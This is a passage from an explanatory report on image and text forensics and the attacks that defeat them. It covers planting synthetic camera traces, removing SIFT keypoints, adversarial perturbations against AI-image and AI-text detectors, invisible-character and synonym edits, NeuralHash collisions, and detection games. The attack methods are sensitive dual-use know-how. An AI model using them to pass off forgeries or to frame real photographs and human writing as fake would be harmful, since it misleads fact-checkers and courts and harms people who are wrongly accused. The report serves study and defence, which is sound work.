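A forger may also need to restore traces that her editing has destroyed. In most cameras, each sensor cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The camera fills in the other two by interpolating from nearby cells, so the colour values in an untouched photograph depend on one another in a regular way. Editing disturbs this pattern, so analysts can look for places where it is missing.

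The simplest way to restore the interpolation pattern is to keep only the colour that each sensor cell would have measured and interpolate the rest again, but this throws away most of the colour information. A better method looks for sensor readings that, after interpolation, would give a picture as close as possible to the forger's. Böhme and Kirchner summarise a test on 1,000 images in which a detector separated original pictures perfectly from manipulated ones before the treatment, but accepted every manipulated picture as original after it.

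But the treated pictures tended to score higher than real photographs. Böhme and Kirchner thought this was because a real camera continues to process the picture after interpolation, which blurs the pattern slightly, whereas the forger's interpolation comes last. An analyst could therefore suspect a trace that is too clean. Böhme and Kirchner suggested blending in part of the untreated picture to lower the scores, but knew of no research on such remedies.

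A similar weakness may affect a much later attack. In *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces*, Fang and Stamm (2022) targeted three tools that look for splices, which are pieces of one photograph pasted into another. The tools compare small patches of a picture to find an area whose traces differ from the rest. Two of them, EXIF-Net and Forensic Similarity Graph, use a Siamese network, a neural network that takes two inputs, here patches, and scores how likely they are to have the same source. The third, Noiseprint, extracts a pattern characteristic of the camera model and maps where it changes.

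The attack runs the whole spliced picture through another neural network, the generator G, which replaces its traces with synthetic ones. Fang and Stamm first trained the generator to imitate the traces of one camera model. They then trained it on pairs of patches, P₁ and P₂, to minimise

−log S(G(P₁), G(P₂)) + the mean squared change to the pixels

where S is the similarity score from a Siamese network. The first term shrinks as the two altered patches appear to come from the same source, and the second keeps the alterations small. The most successful version trained against both Siamese networks at once. Without an attack, the networks wrongly matched 7% and 14% of patches from different camera models. After it they matched 99.9% and 97%, and the results were practically the same for five camera models that the generator had never encountered in training.

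Fang and Stamm then tested the attack on three collections of whole pictures. Columbia has 180 simple splices, DSO-1 has 100 realistic ones and Korus has 220 realistic forgeries. Each has a similar number of authentic pictures. The detection score in the table is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen authentic picture, so guessing gives 0.5. The location score, F1, measures how well the area a tool marks matches the forged area, with 1 for a perfect match.

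| Score and tool | Columbia, before → after | DSO-1, before → after | Korus, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Forensic Similarity Graph | 0.94 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.15 |
| Detection, EXIF-Net | 0.98 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.09 |
| Location, Forensic Similarity Graph | 0.90 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.23 |
| Location, EXIF-Net | 0.91 → 0.66 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
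| Location, Noiseprint | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.75 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.24 |

The attack also lowered Noiseprint's scores, although the generator hadn't been trained against that tool. The average PSNR stayed above 40 decibels, so the changes were hard to see. Fang and Stamm calculated the location scores using whichever threshold gave the tool its best result on each picture, so a real analyst would probably do worse.

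Fang and Stamm count a detection score near zero as a complete success because the tool then confidently gives the wrong answer. But such a score also means that the forgeries looked more uniform than nearly all the real photographs. An analyst who knew about the attack could reverse the test and treat extreme uniformity as suspicious, which would turn a score of 0.08 on DSO-1 into 0.92. Fang and Stamm don't report trying this, and a forger who expected it could train the generator to stop at a normal level of uniformity.

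### Making a real person look pasted in

The same generator can make part of a real photograph look fake. Fang and Stamm applied it only to the part of an authentic picture that showed one woman. The detection tools had correctly rated the original as authentic, but after the attack, the maps from Forensic Similarity Graph, EXIF-Net and Noiseprint all marked the woman as spliced in.

An attacker who published this version could also claim that the woman really was pasted in and that someone had run the original through a tool that hides splices. Such tools exist, so the original's consistent traces wouldn't disprove this. Adding ordinary noise around the woman would also make her stand out, but Fang and Stamm expect that further analysis would then show local processing of a real picture rather than a splice.

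Fang and Stamm give only this one example of making a real object look fake, and they report no success rate for it. The example shows that the attack is possible, but the scores in the table apply only to hiding splices.

### Removing keypoints and planting new ones

Sometimes a forger plants false traces only to cover up an erasure. This happened with copy-move forgeries, in which someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture, for example to cover an object with a patch of grass. The pasted piece comes from the same camera, so a test for foreign traces may miss it. Analysts instead look for repeated content, often with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which finds distinctive spots called keypoints and describes the area around each as a list of numbers. If many keypoints in one area match those in another, one area was probably copied from the other.

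Attackers learned to remove keypoints by slightly changing the image, which leaves the software with nothing to match. But a richly textured area normally has many keypoints, so their absence is suspicious. *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (Costanzo, Amerini and colleagues, 2014) presents three detectors that look for textured areas where keypoints are missing or oddly distributed.

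The forger can respond by planting new keypoints that don't match the ones she removed. Amerini, Barni and colleagues did this in *SIFT keypoint removal and injection for countering matching-based Image Forensics* (2013) by adjusting the contrast in small areas. The new keypoints didn't match those of the original image, and the picture's quality remained comparable. In a companion article, *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013), they used injection to hide the removal in a copy-move forgery and called the resulting forgery forensically undetectable.

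Costanzo and colleagues tested their three new detectors on forgeries made by both removing and injecting keypoints. The forgeries escaped the SIFT-based tools for finding copies, but the new detectors exposed them. In *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo then tried to hide copies without removing keypoints. SIFT describes each keypoint relative to the main direction of the pattern around it. Shifting that direction changes the description, so the copies no longer match even though the keypoints remain.

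### What a forger needs to know

Heavy compression or redrawing a picture with an image generator can erase traces that the forger doesn't know about, and she needs only her own camera to remove its sensor fingerprint. To plant the fingerprint of someone else's camera, she needs information about that camera, and she has to make the rest of the file consistent with the planted fingerprint.

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen list several ways Eve could give herself away. Alice's camera saves JPEG files with particular step sizes. If Eve's file uses different ones, it can't have come directly from that camera, and if she recompresses it with the right ones, she may leave signs of double compression. Her own camera may also interpolate colours differently from Alice's. Böhme and Kirchner add that the metadata and file structure have to fit the supposed camera, which is difficult because many of the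 details depend on one another. Eve can avoid some of these problems by using the same camera model as Alice.

She also has to guess how strong to make the fingerprint, because she can't measure the true one without the camera. A weak fingerprint won't be detected, and an unusually strong one may arouse suspicion. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen let her copy the strength found in one of Alice's photographs with similar content, while Li and colleagues used a fixed amount of change to the image.

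Making a real picture look fake may require less knowledge than imitating a particular camera, because the attacker only has to make one area differ from the rest in a way that looks like a splice. Fang and Stamm's generator needed no information about the camera that took the picture.

Alice's best defence, the triangle test, also depends on her camera and on photographs that Eve never saw. A fact-checker who has only the downloaded picture would need her help to run it.

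## Does theory say who wins between forensic analyst and attacker?

So far, whoever moved last has usually had the advantage. In theory, if both sides play as well as possible, the outcome depends on how much forged images differ from genuine ones and how much change to the image the attacker can tolerate.

### A limit on every test

An analyst can tell disguised forgeries from genuine images only if the two have different probability distributions. Böhme and Kirchner measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

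D(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(I) · log₂(P₀(I) / P₁(I))

Here P₀(I) is the probability of image I among genuine images, P₁(I) is its probability among disguised forgeries, and the sum runs over all possible images. The divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that a genuine image gives that it is genuine rather than a disguised forgery. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and the analyst can do no better than guess.

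Suppose she checks each picture for a single pattern, which 50% of genuine pictures and 90% of forgeries contain. The divergence is

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

A forger then finds an attack that leaves the pattern in only 60% of forgeries, and the divergence drops to about 0.03 bits. This limits every test she could run on the result. If a test flags a share a of genuine pictures and a share b of forgeries, then

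a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ D

With 10% false positives, the analyst can catch at most about 17% of the forgeries, and with no false positives, at most 2%. The best real test does worse than this bound. It flags a random fifth of the pictures that contain the pattern, which wrongly flags 10% of genuine pictures and catches 12% of forgeries.

More observations help the analyst, because the divergences of independent observations add up. A thousand observations give about 29 bits of divergence. She would then expect to see the pattern about 500 times in genuine material and 600 times in forged material, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

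The forger wants to make the divergence zero but can't calculate it because, like the analyst, he has only a model of images. He can bring it to zero for the features in the analyst's model while leaving it large for the images as a whole. Stamm and Liu did roughly this by adding noise that restored the histogram of JPEG coefficients but made the picture noisier. Böhme and Kirchner conclude that a forger can never be certain his model is good enough.

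### The source identification game

Game theory avoids this problem by fixing in advance what the analyst measures. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) describes Böhme and Kirchner's approach as an implicit first step towards a game, since they tried to define a successful attack without tying it to one detector. *A game theoretic approach to source identification with known statistics* (Barni, 2012) made the game explicit, and *The Source Identification Game* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) developed it.

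The analyst receives a sequence of n values and has to decide whether it came from a genuine source or a false one. Each source draws its values independently, and both the analyst and the attacker know the two distributions, P₀ for the genuine source and P₁ for the false one. The attacker takes a sequence from the false source and alters it so that the analyst will accept it as genuine, but the average change per value can't exceed a limit L.

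The analyst looks only at how often each value occurs in a sequence of length n, ignoring order. She must keep the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence below 2^(−λn), where a larger λ means a stricter requirement. Within that limit, she tries to minimise the probability of accepting a false sequence, while the attacker tries to maximise it. Both choose their methods in advance, without seeing the other's choice.

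For long sequences, the analyst has a rule that is best whatever the attacker does. She accepts the sequence if

D(P_z, P₀) < λ − m · log₂(n + 1)/n

where P_z is the observed frequency of each value and m is the number of possible values. The last term is a correction that shrinks as the sequence grows. With two possible values, it is about 0.02 for a sequence of 1,000 and 0.003 for 10,000. She doesn't need to know P₁ or L to apply the rule. The attacker can predict that she will use it, so his best reply is to bring the frequencies as close to P₀ as his limit allows. Neither can then do better by changing method alone, which makes the pair of methods a Nash equilibrium.

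In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) found that the winner depends on the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which they call the security margin. This is the least average effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were heaps of earth. If the distance is at most L, the attacker wins, because the analyst can't make both kinds of error vanish exponentially as the sequences grow. If it is greater than L, the analyst can do this by choosing a small enough λ.

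In the example with one pattern, suppose each value is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is absent, and each changed value counts as a distortion of 1. Genuine sequences have 50% ones on average and false sequences 90%, so the distance is 0.4. An attacker who may change 40% of the values can turn the surplus ones into zeros and win. If he may change only 30%, he typically gets down to 60% ones, and the analyst can still distinguish a long false sequence from a genuine one. With a very small λ, her probability of missing a forgery falls roughly as 2^(−0.064n), because the attacker succeeds only when the false sequence starts with 80% ones or fewer.

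Barni and Tondi use a similar example to separate security from robustness. Suppose random errors, with no attacker, flip 40% of the values in the false sequence. Some zeros become ones, so the sequence still has about 58% ones, which the analyst can distinguish from 50%. An attacker who changes the same number of values, but only ones, can bring the share down to 50%, and the analyst can no longer detect the false sequence.

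In practice, an analyst knows a camera or an editing program only from sample images. When both players learn about the genuine source from the same training sample, the attacker generally does better than when both know the source fully. But Barni and Tondi proved that the security margin stays the same if the training sample grows in proportion to the test sequence. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) extends the game to an attacker who also tampers with the training data.

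### An attacker who works in both directions

These games cover only the forger who wants a false sequence to pass as genuine. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) adds planting. Its attacker alters false sequences by up to Δ₁ per value to make them look genuine, and genuine ones by up to Δ₀ per value to make them look false. Its examples include someone who removes one camera's fingerprint and inserts another's, and intruders who flood a network alarm system with synthetic traffic to overload it.

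The analyst now has to consider that a suspicious sequence may be genuine and that someone planted the suspicious features. She therefore rejects it only if none of the sequences it could have been before a change of up to Δ₀ looks plausible as genuine. This keeps her false positives down but lets more forgeries through. The attacker benefits from her caution even if he never plants anything.

Tondi and colleagues proved that the two limits add up when the measure of change is a proper distance, such as the share of values changed. The attacker then wins if the earth mover's distance is at most Δ₀ + Δ₁. In the example, he no longer needs to change 40% of a false sequence. If he may change 20% of the values in each kind of sequence, he can lower false sequences from 90% ones to 70% and raise genuine sequences from 50% to 70%, so the analyst can't tell them apart.

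Using squared error, the basis of PSNR, can favour the attacker further because it is not a proper distance. With equal limits, the two directions together may cover up to four times either limit, rather than the twice that simple addition would give. The condition for winning stays the same in a version of the game where the analyst minimises a weighted sum of both types of error.

The attacker's best method for long sequences doesn't depend on P₀, P₁ or the analyst's rule. He randomly picks a permitted pattern of change, such as "turn this share of the ones into zeros", and then a random sequence that fits it. There are few patterns compared with the number of sequences, so for long sequences he picks a good one often enough. If the two limits are equal, he doesn't need to know whether the sequence he is altering is genuine.

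This result is much weaker for images of realistic size. The proof guarantees only that the best attack succeeds at most (n + 1)^(m(m − 1)) times as often as the random method. The exponent is 2 for two possible values and 65,280 for 256 brightness levels. The real gap may be far smaller, but the theorem gives a forger little reason to alter a photograph at random.

### A game with measured detectors

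*Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video* (Stamm, Lin and Liu, 2012) studies a forger who deletes frames from a video. Compressed video stores many frames as predictions from other frames plus an error. Deleting frames and compressing the video again makes the errors rise at regular intervals, which a detector can find. The forger can hide this by altering the stored motion vectors, which describe how parts of the picture move between frames. But the vectors then no longer match the movement in the video, and a second detector looks for that mismatch.

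Stamm describes the experiment in detail. The forger chooses an attack strength k between 0 and 1 and aims for an error of

k · (error without the trace) + (1 − k) · (error with the trace)

in each predicted frame. The analyst has a fixed allowance of false alarms and decides how to divide it between the two detectors. The payoff is her probability of detecting the forgery.

At full strength, the attack left the detectors of deleted frames little better than guessing. But the detector of altered motion vectors then found every attack without a false alarm, at least when the encoder had searched exhaustively for the best vectors. With a faster search, which many real encoders use, it needed a higher false-alarm rate. The forger therefore does better with a weaker attack.

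With a false-alarm allowance of 8.3%, the equilibrium strength was 0.4. The analyst's best strategy was to use the whole allowance on the detector of altered vectors, and she caught 38.9% of the forgeries. She caught fewer than half with an allowance of 10% or less, but at least 85% with an allowance of roughly 15% or more. A newsroom that can check flagged videos in other ways might accept that many false alarms, but a court relying on this evidence alone could hardly accept them.

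Barni and Tondi's result covers every attack within the limit, but only for idealised sources. Stamm and colleagues measured real detection rates for one adjustable attack and particular detectors, so their results don't cover a forger who hides the deletion another way.

*A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game* (2017) applies similar reasoning to planted sensor fingerprints. It introduces a detector that uses the picture's noise level to look for planting and, unlike the triangle test, doesn't need a collection of possibly stolen photographs. The forger has to balance a convincing fingerprint against the traces that planting leaves. The framework also covers games where the players have incomplete information.

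### Detectors that anticipate an attack

One practical defence is to train a detector on disguised forgeries as well as ordinary ones. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* (Barni, Stamm and Tondi, 2018) reports that researchers have used this to detect double JPEG compression despite attacks, and to detect several kinds of editing that forgers had tried to hide by compressing the image again. The detector's features must be rich enough to separate originals, ordinary forgeries and disguised ones.

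Retraining a detector helps most against an attacker who doesn't know about it and keeps attacking the old version. An attacker who does know can attack the new version. Some researchers therefore train on the attack that does the most damage to the original detector, hoping that weaker attacks will fail too. Others add features that describe how neighbouring values depend on one another, because these are harder to imitate than a histogram.

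Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, assume a much better-informed attacker. He knows the type of detector, its training data and the full list of features it might use. The analyst keeps secret only the random selection of features on which she bases her decision, which works like a cryptographic key.

In a simple case of their model, a picture has 100 independent features, each averaging +1 in manipulated pictures and −1 in originals, with a standard deviation of 1. The detector labels a picture manipulated if the sum of its features is positive. It almost never errs with all 100 features, and errs about 0.08% of the time with 10.

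An attacker who doesn't know which 10 features the analyst uses can lower all 100 equally until their sum reaches zero, a change of about 1 per feature. This brings him just to the threshold of the full detector, but the sum of the secret 10 is still positive about half the time, so the analyst still detects him. To escape detection about 98% of the time, he has to change each feature by about 1.6, which is 60% more. If the analyst uses fewer than 10 features, escaping is harder still, but the detector also makes more errors when nobody attacks.

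Chen and colleagues tested random selection on detectors of median filtering and of adaptive histogram equalisation, a form of local contrast adjustment. They attacked both the features and the pixels. With random selection, attacks had to be considerably stronger to succeed, and the detectors still performed almost as well on unattacked pictures.

A secret selection of features is easier to manage than a secret algorithm, because an analyst could disclose her selection to experts in court and choose a new one for the next case. But the model assumes that the attacker can't submit pictures and see the verdicts. A public verification tool would let him do both, and he could use the verdicts to work out which features matter. The model also assumes that he only wants to hide manipulation, so the results don't show how well random selection protects a real picture from planted traces.

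### What the games leave out

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other, but the source identification game assumes they are independent. Tondi and colleagues expect their results to extend to statistics of pairs or larger groups of pixels. But 256 brightness levels already give 65,536 possible pairs, so even a large photograph contains few examples of most of them.

The limit on distortion is also hard to set. A forger has to preserve what the picture appears to show, which doesn't require keeping the average change per pixel small. A limit based on pixel values may therefore exclude from the analysis an attack that would fool people, such as redrawing the forgery with an image generator.

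Most importantly, each player in these games chooses once, but real analysts and attackers keep adapting to each other. Barni and colleagues describe this as a loop whose outcome is hard to foresee. The model with attacks in both directions also has only one attacker and one detection rule. In a real dispute, one person may erase a mark from a fake, another may plant it on a genuine picture, and the detector's owner may change the rule in between.

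## Can detectors of unmarked AI images and text be fooled both ways?

Researchers have made detectors of unmarked AI content pass AI-made images and text as genuine, and flag real photographs and human writing as AI-made. The games in the previous section assume that an analyst has chosen what to measure, but these detectors usually learn it from examples, so even their developers may not know exactly what the detectors rely on.

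*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) sorts image detectors into three families. Artifact methods look for low-level traces, such as the regular relations between neighbouring pixels that generators leave when they enlarge a small grid into a full picture. Feature classifiers use a large network, already trained on many pictures, to summarise an image as a list of numbers, and learn which lists are typical of AI. Reconstruction methods run the image through part of a generator and measure how much it changes, since AI-made pictures usually change less than photographs.

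Many text detectors use the word probabilities of a language model. The simplest score for a text of n words is

(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) AI text tends to score higher because generators favour probable words. Other detectors compare two language models, or learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

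### Why a small change is enough

Suppose an image detector multiplies each colour value in a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture AI-made if the total is above zero. A 224 × 224 pixel picture has 150,528 colour values. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, randomly raising or lowering each value by one brightness level typically shifts the total by only about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that all shift the total in the same direction, moving it by about 150. Reversing each change moves the total just as far in the other direction.

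Real detectors are more complicated, but an attacker with full access to one can compute how its score responds to each colour value, adjust the values slightly to move the score in the desired direction, and repeat. This method, called projected gradient descent, keeps every value within a fixed distance of the original. With a limit of 8/255, for example, no colour value changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

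### Attacks on image detectors

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had held up well against compression and blurring. They changed pixels by at most one brightness level. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the fakes pass as real, and changing 4% made about 90% of them pass. Making half of the real images look fake took changes to just under 7% of the pixels, and they were somewhat surprised that this direction was harder.

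The difference almost disappears with a larger change. Hashmi and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 1,000 real images and 1,000 images from generators the detectors hadn't been trained on. They then attacked every image a detector had classified correctly, with full access to the detector and a change limit of 8/255. The table shows five of the results.

| Detector | Fakes classified correctly, before → after | Real images classified correctly, before → after |
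|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 917 → 0 | 948 → 0 |
| D3 | 736 → 24 | 942 → 11 |
| SICA | 716 → 0 | 924 → 0 |
| AEROBLADE | 778 → 0 | 778 → 30 |
| UFD | 1 → 0 | 974 → 0 |

No detector classified more than 1.75% of the images correctly after the attack. But the attack's success rates on fakes can be misleading. The 100% rate against UFD comes from a single image, because UFD had classified nearly every image as real before the attack. Nine of the 20 detectors had identified at most 5.5% of the fakes. The results for OmniAID, D3 and SICA are better evidence, because these detectors worked reasonably well on both real and fake images before the attack and failed on both after it.

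Attacking each image separately takes time. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network that alters any new fake in a single pass. Across 20 combinations of detector and generator, the detectors caught an average of 0.71% of the altered fakes. They did not test whether real images could be altered so that detectors flag them as fake.

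### When the attacker can't see the detector

Companies rarely publish the detectors they sell, so an attacker may have to practise on others. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked public detectors and tested the altered images on detectors that the attack hadn't used. An attack on one detector mainly fooled others of similar design, but an attack on six at once fooled detectors of every design. With changes limited to 16/255, the chance that the seventh detector ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real image fell to between 2% and 36%, depending on which detector was left out of the attack. Ordinary noise of the same size had far less effect. Five independently developed detectors did better, but their scores still fell from 70–93% to 15–67%.

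Eddoubi and colleagues altered both real and generated images, but a ranking score can't separate missed fakes from false alarms on real images. It would fall to zero even if only the detector's ratings of the fakes had changed, so these results don't show how often real photographs were flagged. The changes at this limit also measurably affected image structure, and the researchers don't call them imperceptible.

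They also tested a commercial detector from the company Sightengine on a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread in 2023. The detector first rated the picture as fake with 70% confidence, but rated it as real with 91% confidence after they added noise computed on a different, public detector.

Some attackers can fool detectors without having one to practise on. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) describes image-processing tools that were built with the help of language models from public advice about photographic appearance and evading detection. Most of the tools had little effect, but each of the six detectors tested was vulnerable to at least one.

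Making a real photograph look AI-made is equally simple. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) passed 1,000 photographs of faces through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. An autoencoder compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but a detector that hadn't been trained on such copies classified the great majority as synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues call this laundering. They worry that someone could use it to pass off photographs of real child abuse as AI-generated, so that investigators pay less attention to them. Laundering also hides traces of the camera model.

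The detector correctly classifies the pixels as generated, but the scene is real. Mandelli and colleagues therefore add a second detector to separate laundered photographs from pictures generated from a text prompt, which works because the fine detail of laundered copies remains much closer to that of photographs. The second detector stayed reliable after compression and resizing. This is evidence that it withstands ordinary processing, but doesn't show whether it would withstand a deliberate attack.

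An attacker can also cast doubt on a real photograph without altering it. Young and colleagues describe one who uses the photograph to generate a similar synthetic image. A detector correctly flags the synthetic image, and the attacker cites that result to dispute the original.

### A detector that never calls an image fake

Hashmi and colleagues propose a detector that outputs either "authentic" or "don't know". It searches for an input that would make a known generator reproduce the suspect image, then compares the reproduction with the image. If any of the known generators can reproduce the image closely, the detector outputs "don't know". Otherwise, it certifies the image as authentic relative to those generators.

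The threshold is set so that the detector certifies at most 1% of generated images as real. For one generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold was 0.0365 when set on untouched images and rose only to 0.038 when set on attacked ones. An attacker can still alter a real photograph so that the detector declines to certify it, which in the terms of the four cases erases a mark of authenticity. He can't plant a mark of fakery, because he can't make this detector call a real photograph fake.

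As a tradeoff, the detector certifies few images, and fewer as generators improve. It could certify 1,116 of 3,000 pictures from Reddit against a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 against generators from 2024.

The detector's resistance to planted authenticity is also less certain than the small change in threshold suggests. Hashmi and colleagues attacked it through an approximation of the reconstruction process, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might exceed the threshold. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) gives a reason to expect one. Imperceptible changes to fakes increased the difference between each image and its reconstruction, so three simpler reconstruction detectors took the fakes for real images. The changes also transferred between detectors, and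 detection remained much worse even after ordinary image degradation.

### Attacks on text detectors

For text, the attacker often needs no access to the detector and no optimisation. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied standard edits to both human and AI documents from two public collections and ran nine detectors on the results. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unedited human documents. These are some of the results from the first collection:

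| Detector | AI text flagged, unedited | AI text flagged, synonyms | AI text flagged, invisible characters | Human text flagged, invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | 95% | 98% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Invisible (zero-width) characters are stored in a file but take up no space on the screen. Log-likelihood, the average word probability described above, flagged 98% of human documents that contained them, probably because the repeated character becomes easy to predict, which raises the average. In the second collection, it flagged all 1,440 human documents.

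The same characters made RADAR and RoBERTa, two classifiers trained on examples, miss all the AI text. Someone who inserts them to frame a writer therefore has to know, or guess, what kind of detector will be used. A better language model doesn't necessarily help the defender. With a larger pair of models, Fast-DetectGPT became more accurate on unedited text, but the share of human documents containing invisible characters that it flagged rose from 2% to 99.9%.

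Tests that edit only the AI text can make this failure look like an improvement. The log-likelihood detector ranked an unedited AI document above an unedited human one 75% of the time. That rate rose to almost 100% when only the AI documents contained invisible characters, but fell to 58% when both kinds did.

Software can delete the characters. Doing so restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate back to 1%. Replacing letters with lookalikes, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one, also made some detectors flag around 70% of human documents. Swapping the letters back using a table of 47 lookalikes undid most of the damage. Unicode's much larger table made four of the nine detectors flag more unedited human text, because it changed characters that belonged in the original.

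Cleaning the text can't restore words that have been replaced. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms made AI text less predictable and reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. The substitution hardly ever made human writing look AI-made, so it is useful only for erasing detection signals. The trained classifiers were much less affected, but they had caught only about a quarter of the AI text before the substitution.

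Paraphrasing AI text with an older AI tool, DIPPER, reduced Binoculars' detection rate only to 68%. But paraphrasing human-written documents with DIPPER caused Binoculars to flag 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT to flag 20%. Whether these flags are errors is debatable, as with laundered photographs, because an AI did rewrite the text.

Tools designed for evasion work better. *DAMAGE* (2025) examines 19 "humanizers" and paraphrasing tools, many of them sold to get AI text past detectors, and finds that many existing detectors miss their output. It also presents a detector that was trained on such output and recognises it with few false positives. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) uses one detector to guide the rewriting, and the rewritten text also evades other detectors. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser that was trained by trial and error against detectors and reduced their average detection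 rate for AI texts to 0.1%.

### Accidental false accusations

Detectors can flag human writing as AI-made even when nobody has tampered with it. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, recounted in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Having an AI revise the essays reduced the average to 11.6%. Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing when the text is short. In Shill and Nandi's tests, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

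Newer detectors appear to make far fewer accidental errors. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Three detectors flagged none of them, and a fourth flagged 0.01%. The pages weren't chosen to represent non-native writers, so the test doesn't directly address Liang's finding.

A low accidental error rate is also weak evidence that a detector can withstand deliberate attacks. Shill and Nandi's detectors flagged only 1% of unedited human documents, but some flagged nearly all of the same human documents after an edit invisible to readers. The newer detectors in *IdeaLens* still caught 86% to 100% of AI text with invisible characters. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would treat human text with the same characters.

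### NeuralHash and the second check

A perceptual hash is a compact code for an image that is meant to stay about the same when the image is resized or compressed. Platforms use these codes to recognise known images of child abuse without keeping the images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a perceptual hash has to tolerate small changes, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance.

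In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The hashing system, NeuralHash, used a neural network to describe each picture with 128 numbers. It then computed 96 weighted sums of those numbers and recorded only whether each sum was positive or negative, giving a 96-bit code. Within weeks a developer had extracted the network from Apple's software. Apple said the extracted network was a generic version rather than the final one.

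Researchers then produced both errors. An attacker can evade the list by changing the sign of just one sum, because a single changed bit prevents a match. Making a harmless picture match is harder, because all 96 bits must be right and two unrelated pictures differ in about 48 on average. Researchers with access to the network still managed it. Apple had encrypted the real list, so they used the codes of ordinary pictures as stand-ins. A real attacker would need a flagged code, which he could compute from a flagged image.

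Apple's plan already required about 30 matches before anyone looked at an account. To guard against planted matches, its servers would compute a second, independent perceptual hash from a small copy of each matching picture, and human reviewers would see only pictures that matched on both hashes. An attacker who forced a NeuralHash match would be unlikely to match the second hash too, because he couldn't examine it.

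This protects people from planted matches as long as the second hash stays secret. It doesn't prevent evasion, because a picture that doesn't match the first hash is never checked against the second. Requiring two matches can only increase the number of known images that go undetected. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Young and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes can't support high-confidence public verdicts and that people need to verify matches when the stakes are high.

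### What Microsoft thinks detectors are for

Young and colleagues see AI-based detectors as a last resort for content that has no provenance record or watermark. They expect detectors to be the main defence against malicious content from open-source or custom-built generators. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are around 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to mislead them, and say off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse.

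They also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more harm. They worry most about fakes that a trusted detector misses, but the experiments on real photographs and human writing suggest that false accusations from a trusted detector deserve as much concern.

In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on attacked images cut the success rate of attacks without inside access from 41% to 2%. Young and colleagues expect this to stop less sophisticated attackers. They also recommend giving only trusted partners access, limiting how many images each can submit, and returning a verdict without a confidence score, because an attacker can use small changes in the score to guide the next attempt.

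None of these measures lets the owner of a real photograph prove that it is real. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against a claim that the photograph is fake.

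## How are AI watermarks removed, and how are they forged?

An attacker can remove an AI watermark by redrawing part or all of a picture, and can often forge one after seeing a single marked image. The methods depend on whether the watermark is in the finished pixels or in the noise the generator started from.

### Two places for a watermark

A pixel watermark is a faint pattern w that the provider adds to a finished picture x:

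x_w = x + w

The pattern encodes a short message, such as a number that identifies the AI service. One neural network usually creates the pattern, and another, the decoder, reads the message back. Compression can garble some of the bits, so the detector treats a picture as watermarked if enough bits match the expected message. In an unmarked picture, about half the bits will match by chance. *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 40-bit message, where requiring 26 matches keeps false positives below 5%.

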